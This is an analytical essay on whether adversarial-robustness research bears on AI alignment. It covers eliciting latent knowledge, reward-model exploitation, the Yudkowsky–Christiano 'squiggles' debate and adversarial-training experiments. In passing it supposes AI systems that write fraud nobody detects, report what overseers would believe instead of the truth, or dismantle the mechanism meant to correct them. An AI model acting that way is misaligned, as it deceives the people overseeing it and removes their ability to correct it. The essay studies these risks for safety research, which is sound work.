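Extrapolating from classifiers to alignment may underestimate what current models learn. Image generators draw faces with nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the usual order, although nobody programmed either rule. A model trained on a lot of human writing probably represents kindness, consent and fraud well enough to discuss them. A designer therefore seems unlikely to fail simply by leaving out some part of human values.

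This weakens step 2 for language models, but much of the argument still holds. The vault's human simulator represents human beliefs perfectly and uses them to predict what people will accept. A model might likewise have a good concept of fraud and use it to write fraud that nobody detects. Training has to make the model use the concept to avoid all fraud, and examples cannot do that on their own if "avoid fraud" and "avoid fraud that people would notice" lead to the same behaviour in every one.

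Training data might specify the intended behaviour with help from the learner's bias. A commenter on *Article Review*, a discussion of research on finding latent knowledge in models, disputes the idea that training selects whichever policy exploits the flaws in the reward. The commenter argues that rewards reinforce particular computations inside a network, so an imperfect judge need not produce a dishonest reporter. That seems a sound objection to the claim that it must, but Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The theory of simple networks described earlier offers little reassurance, because gradient descent found the fragile solution in some problems and, given finer labels, the robust one in others.

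### Whether ordinary use reaches the bad inputs

Mild optimisation of a good judge can be fairly safe, because bad inputs do no harm if nobody encounters them. If a random output is faulty with probability $p$, picking the best of $n$ outputs chooses a faulty one with probability at most $np$. In the reward model example, picking the best of ten has at most a 0.01% chance of choosing a faulty output.

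The bound applies only to outputs drawn at random from a source on which the judge is reliable. A gradient-based search can reach inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Even when the bound holds, one failure in 10,000 is excellent for a photo album but unacceptable for a system that makes millions of decisions and whose failures are irreversible.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* applies this reply to the motives of AI systems. It discusses the concern, central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that training produces a tangle of strange drives. They happen to earn high rewards in training but would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or on unfamiliar inputs. Its author takes this concern seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about systems of intermediate capability that could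 help with safety research.

The distinction is reasonable, because a weaker system has fewer options and people can check more of what it does. But while greater capability can expose a system to unusual inputs, an outsider can also supply them on purpose, as attackers do to image classifiers, and then the system's capability hardly matters.

### The argument about "squiggles"

In 2018 Yudkowsky said the robustness of machine learning was one of his two main disagreements with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Yudkowsky thought a network trained on human labels would contain "squiggles" of the kind that adversarial examples expose. He expected that certain inputs would look typical of the training data, but that the network would label them in ways people hadn't intended.

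Christiano replied that he was not sure what "squiggles" meant. He agreed that a model can do badly when its inputs change, but said its designers can then retrain it on the new inputs. He thought the harder case was one where even a few errors are too many, for example because the failing model dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

Later experiments give some support to the hope that training can remove the squiggles. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust network for handwritten digits, the attack had to make changes that were meaningful to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained networks on ImageNet and then looked for changes of $L_2$ size up to 30 that would alter the networks' answers (two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130). These changes also altered the answers of people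 who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size did not.

This kind of success still falls far short of what alignment would need. The networks of Reznik and colleagues were also adversarially trained, and people rejected many of their confident answers on images designed to make the networks disagree. Adversarial training also needs a list of allowed changes and a correct label for each changed input. Nobody has such a list for a system that acts in the world. Asking people to judge each new situation would be slow and sometimes unreliable, since people can be fooled too.

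Squiggles can arise without any non-robust feature for a learner to exploit. Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one with 1.3 times the radius of the other. After a million training examples, it made no errors on ten million new points. But its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres. A person told that every point lies at one of two distances from the centre would have solved the problem at once.

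Some categories may have no simple boundary. For example, whether a business plan will make a profit can depend on tiny details, so a small edit can change the correct answer. A classifier that ignored every small edit would therefore misjudge some plans. A cautious system could look for plans that would succeed under many small variations, but someone would have to decide which variations to consider.

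### Adversarial examples as a warm-up

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. They argue that both problems require a system to behave well across an exponentially large space of inputs, when people can test only a tiny part of it. After more than a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision. They suggest that alignment may be even harder, because it concerns values and intentions as well as perception.

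The comparison between image robustness and alignment is persuasive as a case for a research strategy but weaker as a forecast. The image problem has a clear measure of success, experiments are inexpensive, and people can judge most of the inputs that matter, so a method's failure there is a reason to doubt it on other problems. But alignment may require less than full robustness, because a system that declines to act on strange inputs could be safe, while a classifier that declines to answer would count as wrong. Alignment may also require something that no image experiment tests. For example, a vault AI with flawless perception could locate the diamond exactly and still report what the owner would believe.
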